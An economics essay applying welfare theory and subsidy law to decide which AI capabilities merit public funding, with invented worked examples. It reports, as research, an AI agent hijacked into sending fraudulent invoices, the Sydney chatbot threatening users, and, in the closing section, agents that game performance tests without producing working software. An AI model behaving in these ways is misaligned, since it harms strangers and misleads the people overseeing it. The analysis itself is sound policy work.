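# Which AI Capabilities Deserve Public Subsidy or Mandate? An Externality Test

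## What makes a benefit public rather than private?

Governments pay for some technologies, require others by law and leave most to the market. They face the same choice for particular artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities, meaning things that an AI system, or a tool built around one, can do. A model that drafts a company's letters faster mainly benefits the company, while safety capabilities may also protect people who never paid for them. Examples are verification (checking, ideally by mathematical proof, that a system meets a stated specification), monitoring (watching a system in use so that someone notices and stops harmful behaviour) and robustness (a system's ability to keep behaving as intended under unusual or hostile inputs).

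An externality test sorts capabilities by how much of their value reaches people other than the buyer and seller, and by whether the market would deliver that value anyway. The test draws on subsidy law, the AI safety literature and, above all, welfare economics, the study of how well an economy's use of resources serves its people.

### The basic terms

An externality is a cost or benefit to someone outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. Suppose a small business buys an AI agent to handle its email, and an attacker tricks the agent into sending false invoices to hundreds of strangers. The agent's price did not include the cost to those strangers. Protection against such attacks therefore has an external benefit, which is the part of a capability's value that goes to people who neither make it nor buy it.

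Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay. A lawyer who would pay $100 a month for an AI assistant that costs $20 gets a surplus of $80. However large this surplus is, it is a private benefit and not an external one, because the person who receives it also decides whether to buy.

One person can use a public good without leaving less of it for others, and its supplier cannot easily shut out people who do not pay. In his chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan notes that serving an additional user therefore costs nothing, and concedes that few real things fit so strict a definition. A published method for detecting tampering in AI models comes close, but access to a commercial AI model does not, because the seller can cut off anyone who stops paying and each request uses computing time.

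A spillover is an external effect of research or investment. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) describes improvements that one firm discovers and others "free-ride" on. If an AI company publishes a way of training models to resist hostile instructions, its rivals can adopt the method without paying for the failed attempts that came before it.

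A market failure is a case where free exchange allocates resources poorly and some other arrangement could make people better off. *Why markets do not fail* (Marciano, 2010) traces the term to the economist Francis Bator in 1958. One example is a company that stops testing its AI agents when another test no longer pays for itself, even though the test would be well worth its cost if strangers' safety were counted too.

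### Pigou's rule

The standard remedy goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou and *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). The government taxes activities that harm outsiders, by the amount of the harm, and subsidises activities that help them. The ideal subsidy per unit equals the external benefit of the last unit worth producing.

To illustrate the rule, suppose companies buy q security tests for their AI agents in a year. The first tests find the worst flaws, so each further test is worth a little less to its buyer. The private marginal benefit, the value of one more test to the company that buys it, is 100 − q, with all sums in thousands of dollars. Each test costs 60. It also protects strangers whom a hijacked agent might defraud, and this protection is worth 20.

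Companies buy tests until one more is worth exactly what it costs them, which happens when 100 − q = 60, so the market supplies 40 tests. If we also count the benefit of 20 per test to strangers, the condition becomes (100 − q) + 20 = 60, and the ideal number is 60. A subsidy of 20 per test lowers what companies pay to 40, so they buy tests until 100 − q = 40, which gives the ideal q = 60.

The gain comes entirely from the 20 additional tests. Their value to the companies falls from 60 for the first to 40 for the last, an average of 50, for a total of 1,000. Strangers gain another 400. The tests cost 1,200, so society is better off by 200.

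To get there the government spends 1,200, of which 800 goes to the 40 tests that companies would have bought without help. The calculation treats this 800 as a transfer from taxpayers to companies, neither a gain nor a loss, although in practice raising taxes has costs of its own. Applying the rule also requires a lot of knowledge. *Anatomy of market failure II*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, objects that Pigou's model takes supply, demand and the size of the outside effect as known. Nobody knows how large that effect is for AI safety.

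### Benefits that the market already supplies

The same subsidy of 20 would be wasteful if strangers still gained 20 from each of the first 30 tests but nothing from later ones, perhaps because 30 tests catch every flaw that could hurt an outsider. Without the subsidy, companies would still buy 40 tests, which is now the ideal number, and strangers would receive a benefit worth 600 for free. With it, companies would buy 20 more tests, worth 1,000 to them and nothing to anyone else, at a cost of 1,200, so society would lose 200.

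The strangers' 600 is an inframarginal externality, an external benefit that the market already supplies in full, so a subsidy adds nothing. The idea comes from *Externality* (1962), in which Buchanan and Stubblebine argued that an external effect matters for policy only if dealing with it would change what people do and leave them better off on balance. They concluded that "the observation of external effects, taken alone, cannot provide a basis for judgment" about whether to intervene (quoted in Knowledge Problem).

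The same post gives the example of a keen gardener whose flowers delight the whole street. A neighbour who gives the gardener $20 in thanks gets no extra flowers, because the gardener has already planted about as many as anyone could want to plant. This also applies to vaccination, which is closer to a policy question. Someone who fears illness enough will get vaccinated anyway, so paying them transfers money without changing the number of people vaccinated (Knowledge Problem, 2007).

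Outsiders may also want more of something but value the increase at less than it would cost. Offsetting Behaviour (2012), another economics blog, describes an ugly T-shirt that does $20 worth of harm to a bystander and would cost its wearer $100 to change. The annoyance is real, but the efficient outcome is that the shirt stays on. The blog points to a working paper by Eli Dourado that applies the distinction between marginal and inframarginal externalities to cybersecurity, probably the nearest parallel to AI safety tools. A company that sells an AI coding assistant will repair a fault that wipes its customers' files, because the customers would otherwise leave. People who rely on those customers' websites also benefit, but that is no reason for the government to pay for a repair the company would make anyway.

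### Coase's reply

Ronald Coase criticized Pigou's approach on different grounds. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that taxing or banning a harmful activity often leads to poor results, because stopping the harm also hurts somebody. In his example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy a further $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs an extra $3. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the herd cut back to two, and a cattle-raiser who keeps the third steer gives up that $3. The third steer costs the cattle-raiser the same either way, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

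Later economists turned this into the Coase theorem. In Medema's (2020) careful modern version, if people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, resources go to efficient uses whoever holds the rights at the start. Further assumptions about people's tastes and wealth are needed to show that those uses are the same in every case. Where the theorem roughly holds, no subsidy is needed to correct an externality. For example, two banks whose AI agents settle payments with each other can write safety requirements into a contract, since each knows who the other is and has plenty at stake.

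Coase thought that bargaining usually had costs, because people must find out whom to deal with, tell them they want to deal, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. With millions of strangers, each step becomes expensive. The strangers in the testing example cannot tell in advance which of them a hijacked agent will defraud, so they do not know that they have a bargain to make. If a million people share the $20,000 benefit of one test, each has two cents at stake, less than the price of a message inviting them to contribute. Few of them could judge whether a company had done the test properly. Each would also do best by letting the others pay, since the test protects people whether or not they contribute.

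Buchanan was more hopeful about that last difficulty. Marciano shows that from the early 1950s Buchanan believed people are ready to pay for the goods they use and for the side effects of using them. The economist Richard Musgrave had argued the opposite in 1939, reasoning that if people contributed willingly, governments everywhere would not have to compel them to pay tax. Buchanan's view fits neighbours and clubs, but Musgrave's is much more convincing when strangers each have only two cents at stake.

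High bargaining costs remove one objection to public support, but they do not show that the state will do better or that a given programme is worth having. Coase accepted that government rules might be the cheaper way to deal with something like factory smoke, which affects a vast number of people. He also insisted that governments make mistakes and that their administration costs money.

### Why markets do too little research

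Much of what a government might fund in AI safety is research, which has its own externality problem. Richard Nelson described the problem in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962) gave it the form that economists still use. Arrow starts from the premise that research produces information, which is hard to sell.

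Research is risky, and nobody will insure it because a firm insured against failure would have less reason to succeed. A firm also has trouble keeping the results to itself. Arrow gives the example of costly tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose uses the discovery, and so does a rival who is prompted to try related metals, but no patent system could make them all pay. Selling the information privately runs into a paradox, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay.

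Information costs almost nothing to pass on, so its efficient price is close to zero, and at that price nobody earns anything by producing it. A patent restores the reward by keeping some people from using the discovery. Arrow expected these problems to be worst for basic research, whose results are used mainly in other people's research. He concluded that the government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance part of it.

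Arrow also pointed out that an inventor may not be able to collect all the consumer surplus an invention creates. If an inventor licenses a production method that cuts a competitive industry's unit cost from $10 to $9, the inventor can charge a royalty of $1, leaving the price at $10, and collect the whole saving. If the method cuts the cost from $10 to $1, the most profitable course may be to let the price drop to $6 and sell far more. Buyers then gain $4 a unit that the inventor doesn't receive. This surplus is a private benefit of each sale, but the inventor's inability to collect it weakens the incentive to invent, most of all for the largest inventions.

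Nelson later thought this view too narrow. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still held that universities and public laboratories suit basic research better than companies do, since they are more used to publishing everything they find. But he no longer believed that market failure explains why universities do research. To explain that, he thought, one has to study how universities and the other institutions involved actually work. He had also given up the idea that basic research proceeds without regard to practical use, since much of it sets out to solve practical problems, and he named computer science as an example. AI safety research also fits that description well, since much of it begins with a fault in a working system.

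### How large the spillovers are

In 2004, William Nordhaus used data on American business from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the value of new technologies goes to the firms that develop them. If innovators kept the savings from better methods, profits would rise sharply whenever productivity grew quickly, but they barely rose. Tabarrok (2023), in *R&D is a Huge Externality*, uses Nordhaus's figures to put the share that firms keep at about 2%. Nearly all the rest goes to customers, as lower prices and better products, or to competitors who copy the technology.

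Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, addressed a complication that Nordhaus's method leaves out. One firm's research helps others that work on similar technology, but it can also take customers from firms that sell similar products, and a firm that invests to win those customers may do too much research. They measured how close American firms were to one another in technology and, separately, in their product markets, then estimated how each firm's research affected the others. To check that research was the cause, they used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which altered firms' research spending for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The benefits to other firms outweighed the harm, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018),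 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of society's return to the firm's return on an additional dollar of research had risen from about 3 to about 4, so roughly three quarters of the return went to others.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Nordhaus counted everything that innovators fail to capture, and much of that is consumer surplus, which is not an externality of the sale. Bloom and colleagues measured spillovers between firms. Only a measure like theirs comes close to the quantity in Pigou's rule, the external benefit of the last unit. Tabarrok also reports an estimate by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers that a dollar of research and development yields about $14 of value. Jones and Summers imagined halting all research for a year and added up the growth that the economy would permanently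 lose. Their estimate also differs from Pigou's quantity because it is an average over all research, and the next dollar may well yield less.

All of these figures cover research in general, from household goods to medicine and software. They make a good case for public support of research in general, and the US National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reached the same conclusion after weighing several serious theoretical objections. But they can't be used to rank AI capabilities, because someone could cite the same average spillover for a better photo filter and a better way of catching a hijacked agent. The average may not even hold for consumer products. To compare the two capabilities, we need to know what each does for people who never bought it.

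## What does the externality test ask of an AI capability?

Five questions separate a better photo filter from a better way of catching a hijacked agent:

1. Who benefits from the capability, and who gets hurt when it is missing?
2. How much of that value can its maker charge for?
3. Would companies build it and use it anyway?
4. Does it also help people do harm?
5. Is public action worth its cost?

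Most of these questions restate rules that governments already apply to subsidies of any kind. The question about harm comes from researchers who study dangerous technologies. We can express the answers in dollars per dollar of additional spending (spending on the capability that would not have happened without public support) and combine them with a short formula.

### Who benefits and who pays?

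Nobody notices the frauds a protective capability prevents, so the easiest way to see whom the capability helps is to imagine its absence. Without monitoring, the hijacked email agent sends strangers fake invoices and, if it can also pay bills, may drain its owner's account. Monitoring protects both the strangers and the owner, but only the owner pays for it.

The private benefit, p, is the value that each additional dollar brings to the capability's makers and buyers, including consumer surplus. The external benefit, e, is the value it brings to everyone else. A p of 0.6 means that makers and buyers gain 60 cents per additional dollar. Companies already do the work that pays for itself, so p is usually below 1 for the extra work that a subsidy buys. It can exceed 1 where buyers keep so much of the value that the maker cannot cover the cost, as with the largest inventions in Arrow's analysis.

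Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit drew a similar distinction in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). Direct alignment means that an AI system pursues its operator's goals, while social alignment also takes into account its effects on other people. An agent that buys up concert tickets serves its operator at other fans' expense. Operators will pay for direct alignment, since an agent that ignores instructions is useless to them, but few will pay to make their agent leave tickets for others. Korinek and Balwit therefore see direct alignment mainly as an engineering problem, and social alignment as a conflict of interests that needs governance. Their distinction does not quite match the one between p and e, because work on direct alignment also protects strangers. Preventing hijacking, for example, keeps an agent serving its operator and protects the people a hijacked agent could harm.

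When a maker or buyer can charge the people it protects, value moves from e to p. For example, a bank might buy monitoring for the agents that handle its customers' accounts. The customers aren't party to the sale, but the bank can charge them for safer accounts and will lose them if their money disappears. Their benefit reaches the bank through its prices, so it belongs in p. The stranger who receives a fake invoice has no account with anyone involved, so the benefit to them stays in e.

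The size of e also depends on whose welfare the funder counts. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government guidance that departments must follow when they propose significant spending, defines social value as value to UK residents, with exceptions such as foreign aid. That definition leaves out most of e for a tool that protects people in fifty countries.

### Would it happen anyway?

Additionality, a, is the share of public money that produces work which would not have happened without it. If a company that had budgeted $900,000 for safety work receives a $1 million grant and spends only the grant on that work, $100,000 of the spending is new and a is 0.1. If a subsidy also draws in the recipient's own money, all of the new spending counts, so a can exceed 1.

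Subsidy lawyers treat additionality as a condition of support. Under the UK's Subsidy Control Act 2022, a subsidy should change the recipient's behaviour in a way that would not happen otherwise, and it should not normally cover costs the recipient would have paid anyway. Both conditions also appear in Article 366 of the trade agreement between the UK and the EU, according to *Main changes in UK subsidy control under the Act*, a set of slides by barristers at Landmark Chambers. The EU's starting point is stricter. Governments generally may not give companies financial help unless the European Commission has approved it in advance or a standing exemption covers it, according to the law firm CMS's *UK subsidy control guide*. When the Commission assesses aid for research, it looks for an "incentive effect", its term for additionality.

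UK government officials call outcomes that would have occurred anyway "deadweight". They measure it against "business as usual", in which companies and public bodies keep pursuing their own aims without new policy. They warn in their guidance that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look better than it is. This mistake is especially tempting in AI, where products change every few months. An applicant who compares a proposed monitoring tool with the agents on sale today ignores the protections that companies will add over the next two years because customers demand them.

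People may also build a safeguard and then not use it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the permissive action links that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented them, their introduction lagged for years, and somebody may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A company that installs a subsidised monitoring tool and switches off its alerts protects nobody, so e should include only the protection from safeguards that people keep using.

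The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If that is roughly right, a subsidy for a basic safety capability adds nothing in the very long run, and is valuable only because it brings the capability sooner. A government that brings a good defence forward by two years should therefore count two years of protection in e. That may still be a great deal if a dangerous capability arrives during those two years.

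### Does it also help people do harm?

The external harm, h, is the damage that each additional dollar does to outsiders. A program that finds security flaws can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Safety research can have a capability spillover, a general increase in AI ability, which may cause other harms.

Subsidy law is of limited help here. The Act directs UK public authorities weighing a subsidy's negative effects to consider, in particular, competition, investment and trade. Those effects matter if one AI company gets a grant and its rivals do not, but the Act's list does not mention misuse.

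The concern with misuse comes from work on differential technological development, which Bostrom introduced in "Existential Risks" (2002). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the idea to explore how the timing of advanced AI, relative to other technologies, affects the risks. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues extended it to innovation policy in general in *Differential technology development* (2022). They propose that funders and regulators look for chances to delay technologies that increase a particular risk and advance those that reduce it, much as governments have promoted low-emission technology to limit climate change. They present this as one consideration among several, not as a replacement for broader oversight of innovation.

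Sandberg, a co-author of that proposal, distinguishes three ways in which one technology can make another safer. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a power plant. A defensive technology limits the damage, and a substitute serves the same purpose at less risk, as solar power does for coal. For AI, examples of the three might be training that makes a model resist hostile instructions, a mail filter that catches invoices from hijacked agents, and a narrow model that does one job without any dangerous skills.

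One of Sandberg's examples of the approach is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A powerful quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, so cryptographers are preparing replacements before one exists. Sandberg also sees an advantage in having many possible funders. When many actors could each release a dangerous technology, one actor's misjudgement is enough to cause harm. By the same logic, a useful safety project can go ahead if just one funder recognises its worth. This is good for the world, but it also gives the next funder a reason to check whether somebody has already paid.

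The test assumes that we can tell helpful technologies from harmful ones in advance. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials saw no significant military or economic value in the work, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers then used the translated book in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks that prediction is easier when a danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. Prediction is hard for general-purpose technologies because they have too many possible uses to foresee. On this reasoning, we can credibly estimate h for a program that checks one kind of code for one kind of flaw, but we can hardly do so for a general AI model.

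Governments can also do this without cash. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses giving beneficial projects preferential access to computing power. Governments could also slow the risky technology down. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats this mainly as a way to learn about a technology before it spreads, but notes that it also gives time to develop safeguards, and that harms may be harder to mitigate once the technology operates on a large scale.

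In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took up the positive half of the idea as defensive acceleration, which means investing heavily in defensive technologies to counter offensive uses. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that this will be enough, because some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe by default, and would rather build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide.

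In terms of the test, this objection is that e is small in some domains. A dollar spent on vaccines buys little protection if an attacker can design a virus to evade them. A defence can also pass the test and still leave an unacceptable danger, because the test applies only to the next dollar spent, not to the total danger that remains. But Barnett and Scher's example does not carry over easily to software. When a maintainer repairs a flaw in widely used code, an update can fix it on millions of computers within days, whereas a vaccine has to be made, shipped and injected. Governments may therefore need restrictions in biology and subsidies in computer security.

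Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, offers an argument for the other side, that faster science favours defence. New technologies tend to be expensive and to need many skilled people, so large organisations get them first. Most people don't want to hurt others, so the groups that want to use new technology for harm tend to be small. Suppose the number of available capabilities grows at a rate g each year, that a share s of them is useful for defence and a share o for attack, and that small groups get each one T years after large organisations. The ratio of the defensive capabilities that large organisations hold to the offensive ones that small groups hold is then

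(s/o) × (1 + g)^T

This ratio rises with g, even if science produces far more means of attack than of defence. In an invented example with a ten-year delay, the head start multiplies s/o by 1.34 at 3% growth and by 1.48 at 4%. Clancy also allows for AI that gives small groups early access to some capabilities they would otherwise wait for. If these groups get half of those capabilities at once, the multipliers fall to 1.15 and 1.19, so faster growth still helps defenders, but much less.

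Clancy estimates that an extra year of better science would lower the annual death toll from new biological dangers by only about 0.26%, assuming science reduces these dangers as fast as it reduces ordinary causes of death. But it would also bring the dangers forward by a year, and would have to cut the annual risk of extinction by about 2% to make up for that. The model also leaves out attacks by states and gives every capability equal weight, although a single weapon with no defence could matter more than many useful tools.

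Clancy concludes that funders should pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with separate instruments. That seems right for AI too. A government cannot justify a general subsidy for AI research by saying that progress favours defenders, but it may be able to justify a grant for a specific defence.

### Is public action worth its cost?

Suppose the government spends G dollars on a capability. Of this, aG pays for additional work, and the rest replaces money that the recipients would have spent anyway. The replacement moves money from taxpayers to companies, so, as in the security test example, it counts as neither a gain nor a loss. The additional work uses resources worth aG. For each dollar of those resources, makers and buyers gain p dollars of benefits, while outsiders gain e dollars of benefits and suffer h dollars of harm. The net value of the work is aG(p + e − h −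 1), where the 1 is the cost of the work.

Raising the money has a cost too, because taxes discourage people from working, investing and buying. The cost of public funds, λ, is the economic loss from raising a dollar of tax, over and above the dollar itself. It applies to all of G, including the part that achieves nothing. The subsidy passes if the net value of the additional work is greater than λG, and dividing both sides by G gives

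a(p + e − h − 1) > λ

We can rearrange this to show how large the external benefit has to be:

e − h > (1 − p) + λ/a

The net benefit to outsiders must cover the part of the cost that makers and buyers would not recover, plus the tax cost of the whole programme spread over the part that adds something. If the tax cost per unit of public spending, λ, is 0.3, it adds 0.375 to the required benefit when the share of spending that adds something, a, is 0.8, and 3 when a is 0.1.

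Analysts usually multiply a programme's cost by between 1 and 1.5, so λ is usually between 0 and 0.5. Bastani (2023), in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, gives an example in which a tax increase costs people a dollar but reduces other tax revenue by 20 cents. The government ends up with 80 cents, so each dollar it raises costs people 1/0.8, or $1.25, and λ is 0.25. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) uses 30% as the standard benchmark in public finance. Bos, van der Pol and Romijn, in *Should CBA's include a correction for the marginal excess burden of taxation?*, list official rates of 25% in the 1992 US federal guidelines and, for transport projects, 20% in Denmark and Slovenia and 30% in Sweden. Most governments make no correction. Spackman (2021) reports that no method of calculating λ has won wide acceptance.

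Three cases with invented numbers show how the parts of the formula interact. The first is a tool that finds flaws in shared software, the free code that many products rely on and few companies pay to maintain. Little of this work would happen without support, so a is 0.8. The tool's makers and users gain 0.5 per dollar, the many people who depend on the code gain 3, and attackers who get the tool do harm worth 0.5. The second is a feature that summarises meetings, which companies already compete to sell. The third is a safeguard that AI companies already build, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison.

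| Invented case | a | p | e | h | Net gain per dollar, λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw finder for shared software | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Meeting summariser | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.29 | −0.49 |
| Safeguard that firms already build | 0.05 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.26 |

With λ at 0.3, the flaw finder gains $1.30 for every dollar the government spends, and the summariser loses 29 cents. The safeguard has the largest external benefit but loses 6 cents, because most of that benefit is an inframarginal externality and 95% of the money pays for protection the public would have had anyway.

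Estimates of a, e and h will often be little better than guesses. The UK government advises its analysts to calculate "switching values", the points at which a changed assumption would reverse the decision. The flaw finder fails the test only if a falls below 0.15 or h rises above about 2.1, so an official who is unsure whether h is 0.5 or 1 can still approve it. The safeguard passes if a exceeds 0.0625, which no one could distinguish from 0.05 in practice, so we can say only that the safeguard is a marginal case.

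The results in the table also depend heavily on λ, which Bos and colleagues argue should normally be zero. The taxes that distort people's choices most, such as income tax, also reduce inequality, and Bos and colleagues assume that this benefit roughly cancels the loss from distortion. With λ at zero, all three cases pass, even the summariser, and additionality affects only the size of the gain. This rule would be generous to AI companies, which would receive most of the money that adds nothing. But Bos and colleagues also set out a fuller measure of welfare that separately counts how a policy itself redistributes income. A transfer from ordinary taxpayers to AI companies' shareholders would probably count as a loss there.

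A positive λ also changes the result for the security tests, where Pigou's rule recommended a subsidy of 20 per test. In thousands of dollars, the government spent 1,200 and total spending on tests rose by 1,200, because companies put 800 of their own money into the new tests. So a is 1, p is 0.83 and e is 0.33, and the net value is 0.17 per dollar, well short of 0.3. Subtracting a tax cost of 360 from the original gain of 200 leaves society with a loss of 160. A subsidy of 5 per test would do better, with a gain of 20. Paying 20 for each test after the fortieth and nothing for the others would do better still. That would cost the government only 400 and leave a gain of 80, but officials would need to know how many tests companies would have bought without help.

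The formula omits one harm that is considered in subsidy law. A grant can help its recipient undercut rivals even when it produces no additional work, but h includes only the harm from additional work. Officials planning a large grant to a single AI company should therefore subtract the damage to competition separately.

A subsidy that passes may still be the wrong instrument. Under the Act, a public authority should not use a subsidy if it could reach the same objective by less distortive means. The UK government's *Subsidy control principles assessment guide* tells authorities to explain why they have not chosen regulation, direct provision, or loans and investment on commercial terms. For the flaw finder, direct provision might mean that a public laboratory builds the tool and runs it on the most widely used code. For the safeguard that most firms already build, the obvious alternative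 is a legal duty on the firms that don't.

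## Which safety work will AI companies do without public help?

How much a safety grant adds depends on what AI companies would do without it, which depends largely on how much of the damage from unsafe AI they bear themselves.

### Why companies pay for safety

Companies lose customers and money when their products misbehave. No business will give an agent access to its email if the agent obeys any stranger who writes to it. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, an alter ego called Sydney threatened users, which hurt the company's reputation. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give this example in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They add that companies also do some safety research to comply with regulation and some to make their products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which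 trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique. It also makes models much more helpful, so companies have good reason to use it without a subsidy.

These motives weaken when the harm falls on someone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim is harmed, but the company may lose nothing. Competition weakens these motives further, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, but most such efforts are voluntary, and there is little evidence on how well they work in the long run.

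### A provider and its clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how far the profit motive leads an AI provider to invest in safety. In its model, the provider sells access to several competing client firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it may also give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then pays a penalty or loses business. In the main version of the model, the provider suffers none of these losses and cares about safety only because clients will pay more for a safer chatbot.

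The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train its model on.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The clients compete by choosing how much to sell.

At every step the companies foresee what will follow, so Tsoy solves the model from the last step backwards. The client's cost per unit sold is

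c = c₀ + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

c₀ is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents before anyone invests in safety, n is the provider's safety data and k is the client's own. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents fall as data grows. Tsoy takes the shape of this curve from studies of how AI models' errors shrink with more training data. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it suits a travel agency's work less well than the agency's own records. We call the sum k + n^ρ the client's safety level. It starts at 1 because n counts the model's original safety training as one unit.

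Each client has a target for this level:

target = (βbV/r)^(1/(1+β))

V is the profit a client loses when its cost per unit rises by $1, and r is the price of a unit of the client's own safety data. The client makes up any shortfall between the provider's work and the target, so if the provider does more, the client does less by the same amount.

### Ten travel agencies

We illustrate these formulas with invented numbers. Ten agencies each sell 32,500 trips at $450, and each trip costs them $350. Without safety work, accidents add $10 to the cost of a trip. The agencies' trips are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated goods and 1 identical ones). A unit of safety data costs an agency $1,000 and the provider $500. We set β at 1 and ρ at ½, so 25 units of the provider's data do as much for an agency as 5 of its own. The provider charges a flat subscription and gets half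 the gain from each bargain.

An agency that cuts its cost per trip by $1 gains about $40,000, of which $32,500 is savings on its existing trips and the rest comes from customers it wins from rivals. Accidents therefore cost it $400,000 at a safety level of 1 and $20,000 at a level of 20. It aims for level 20, where another unit of data would cost more than the accidents it would prevent.

The ten agencies would make more money if they all stopped at 10 units. When they all cut costs by $1, competition passes most of the saving on to travellers, and each agency gains only $10,000. Agencies buy the other ten units largely to take customers from one another. If we also count the travellers' gain from lower prices, the best level is 19.4 units, so competition still pushes the agencies slightly too far.

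Tsoy proves that competing clients always set a safety target at least as high as the one that maximizes industry profit. They exceed the level that is best for firms and customers together only when they have enough rivals with similar enough products. But as the number of clients grows, each one sells less, earns less and has less to lose from accidents, so it lowers its target.

The provider, by contrast, collects too little data. In the example it collects 25 units, and each agency adds 15 of its own. If the provider collected 100 units, its costs would rise by $37,500, but each agency could buy five fewer units, saving the ten of them $50,000 in total. The provider would receive only half of that saving, $25,000, so it stops at 25 units. The agencies would gain by paying for the extra data together, but each bargains alone. If the provider's fee rose with use, it would collect only 16.5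 units.

In this example, the provider's shortfall wastes money without making any chatbot less safe. The agencies reach a level of 20 whether the provider collects 25 units or 100. More work by the provider reduces accidents only once it has done everything the agencies would have done themselves.

### What subsidies would change

Tsoy finds that subsidizing clients raises safety while they are still investing, and that subsidizing the provider raises it only after the clients have stopped. The travel agency example shows how large the difference can be.

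If the government pays half the cost of the agencies' safety data, their target rises from 20 to 28 units, and each agency's accident costs fall from $20,000 to about $14,000. The government spends about $129,000. Some of that money replaces safety work by the provider, which cuts its own data from 25 units to about 6 because its work now saves the agencies less.

Suppose instead that it pays half the provider's costs, which takes only about $25,000. The provider goes from 25 units to 100, which will impress an official who looks only at the provider's accounts. But each agency responds by buying 10 units rather than 15. Total spending on safety falls, since the provider spends $37,500 more and the agencies spend $50,000 less. The subsidy saves the industry money but prevents no accidents. To make the chatbots any safer, the subsidy would have to cover more than three quarters of the provider's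 costs, at which point the agencies would buy nothing.

The provider subsidy might still be worth having to fix the bargaining problem, and Tsoy suggests recovering part of its cost by taxing the companies that benefit. But it is a poor way to protect strangers. Measuring additionality for safety work in an AI supply chain requires counting the effects on every company in the chain, not just the one that receives the money.

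### What the model leaves out

The finding that agencies buy too much safety also depends on which harms we count. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds up the firms' profits and what customers gain from buying. It leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, except what reaches the firms as fines and lost business. An appendix adds this harm. If accidents that cost an agency $10 a trip also did its travellers $10 of uncompensated harm, the best safety level in the example would be 26.5, well above the 20 that the agencies choose. The agencies buy too little safety whenever uncompensated harm exceeds about 77 cents per trip. The same arithmetic would apply to harm to strangers if that harm grew with the number of trips.

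Counting this harm can lower the best level of safety investment if most of the harm comes from risks that training cannot remove. Safety work lowers costs, which increases sales and exposes more people to those risks.

Tsoy also assumes that clients are alike and that adopting AI does not drive any of them out of business. The provider in the main version has no reputation to lose, but this matters less than it seems, because moving existing accident costs from clients to the provider changes the fee and not the safety level. A more serious limit is that the model covers only frequent, lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, where the external harm could be largest and where a company cannot learn from a long record of small accidents.

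### Can market prices keep AI agents in line?

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies a danger closer to those that Tsoy leaves out. He asks what happens when firms give computing capacity to AI agents that do not quite share their owners' aims. For example, a software company's agent can use its capacity to write good software or to pass performance tests without writing software that works. The agent is rewarded partly for the firm's profit and partly for the test score. Pinter calls capacity used to raise the score "diversion".

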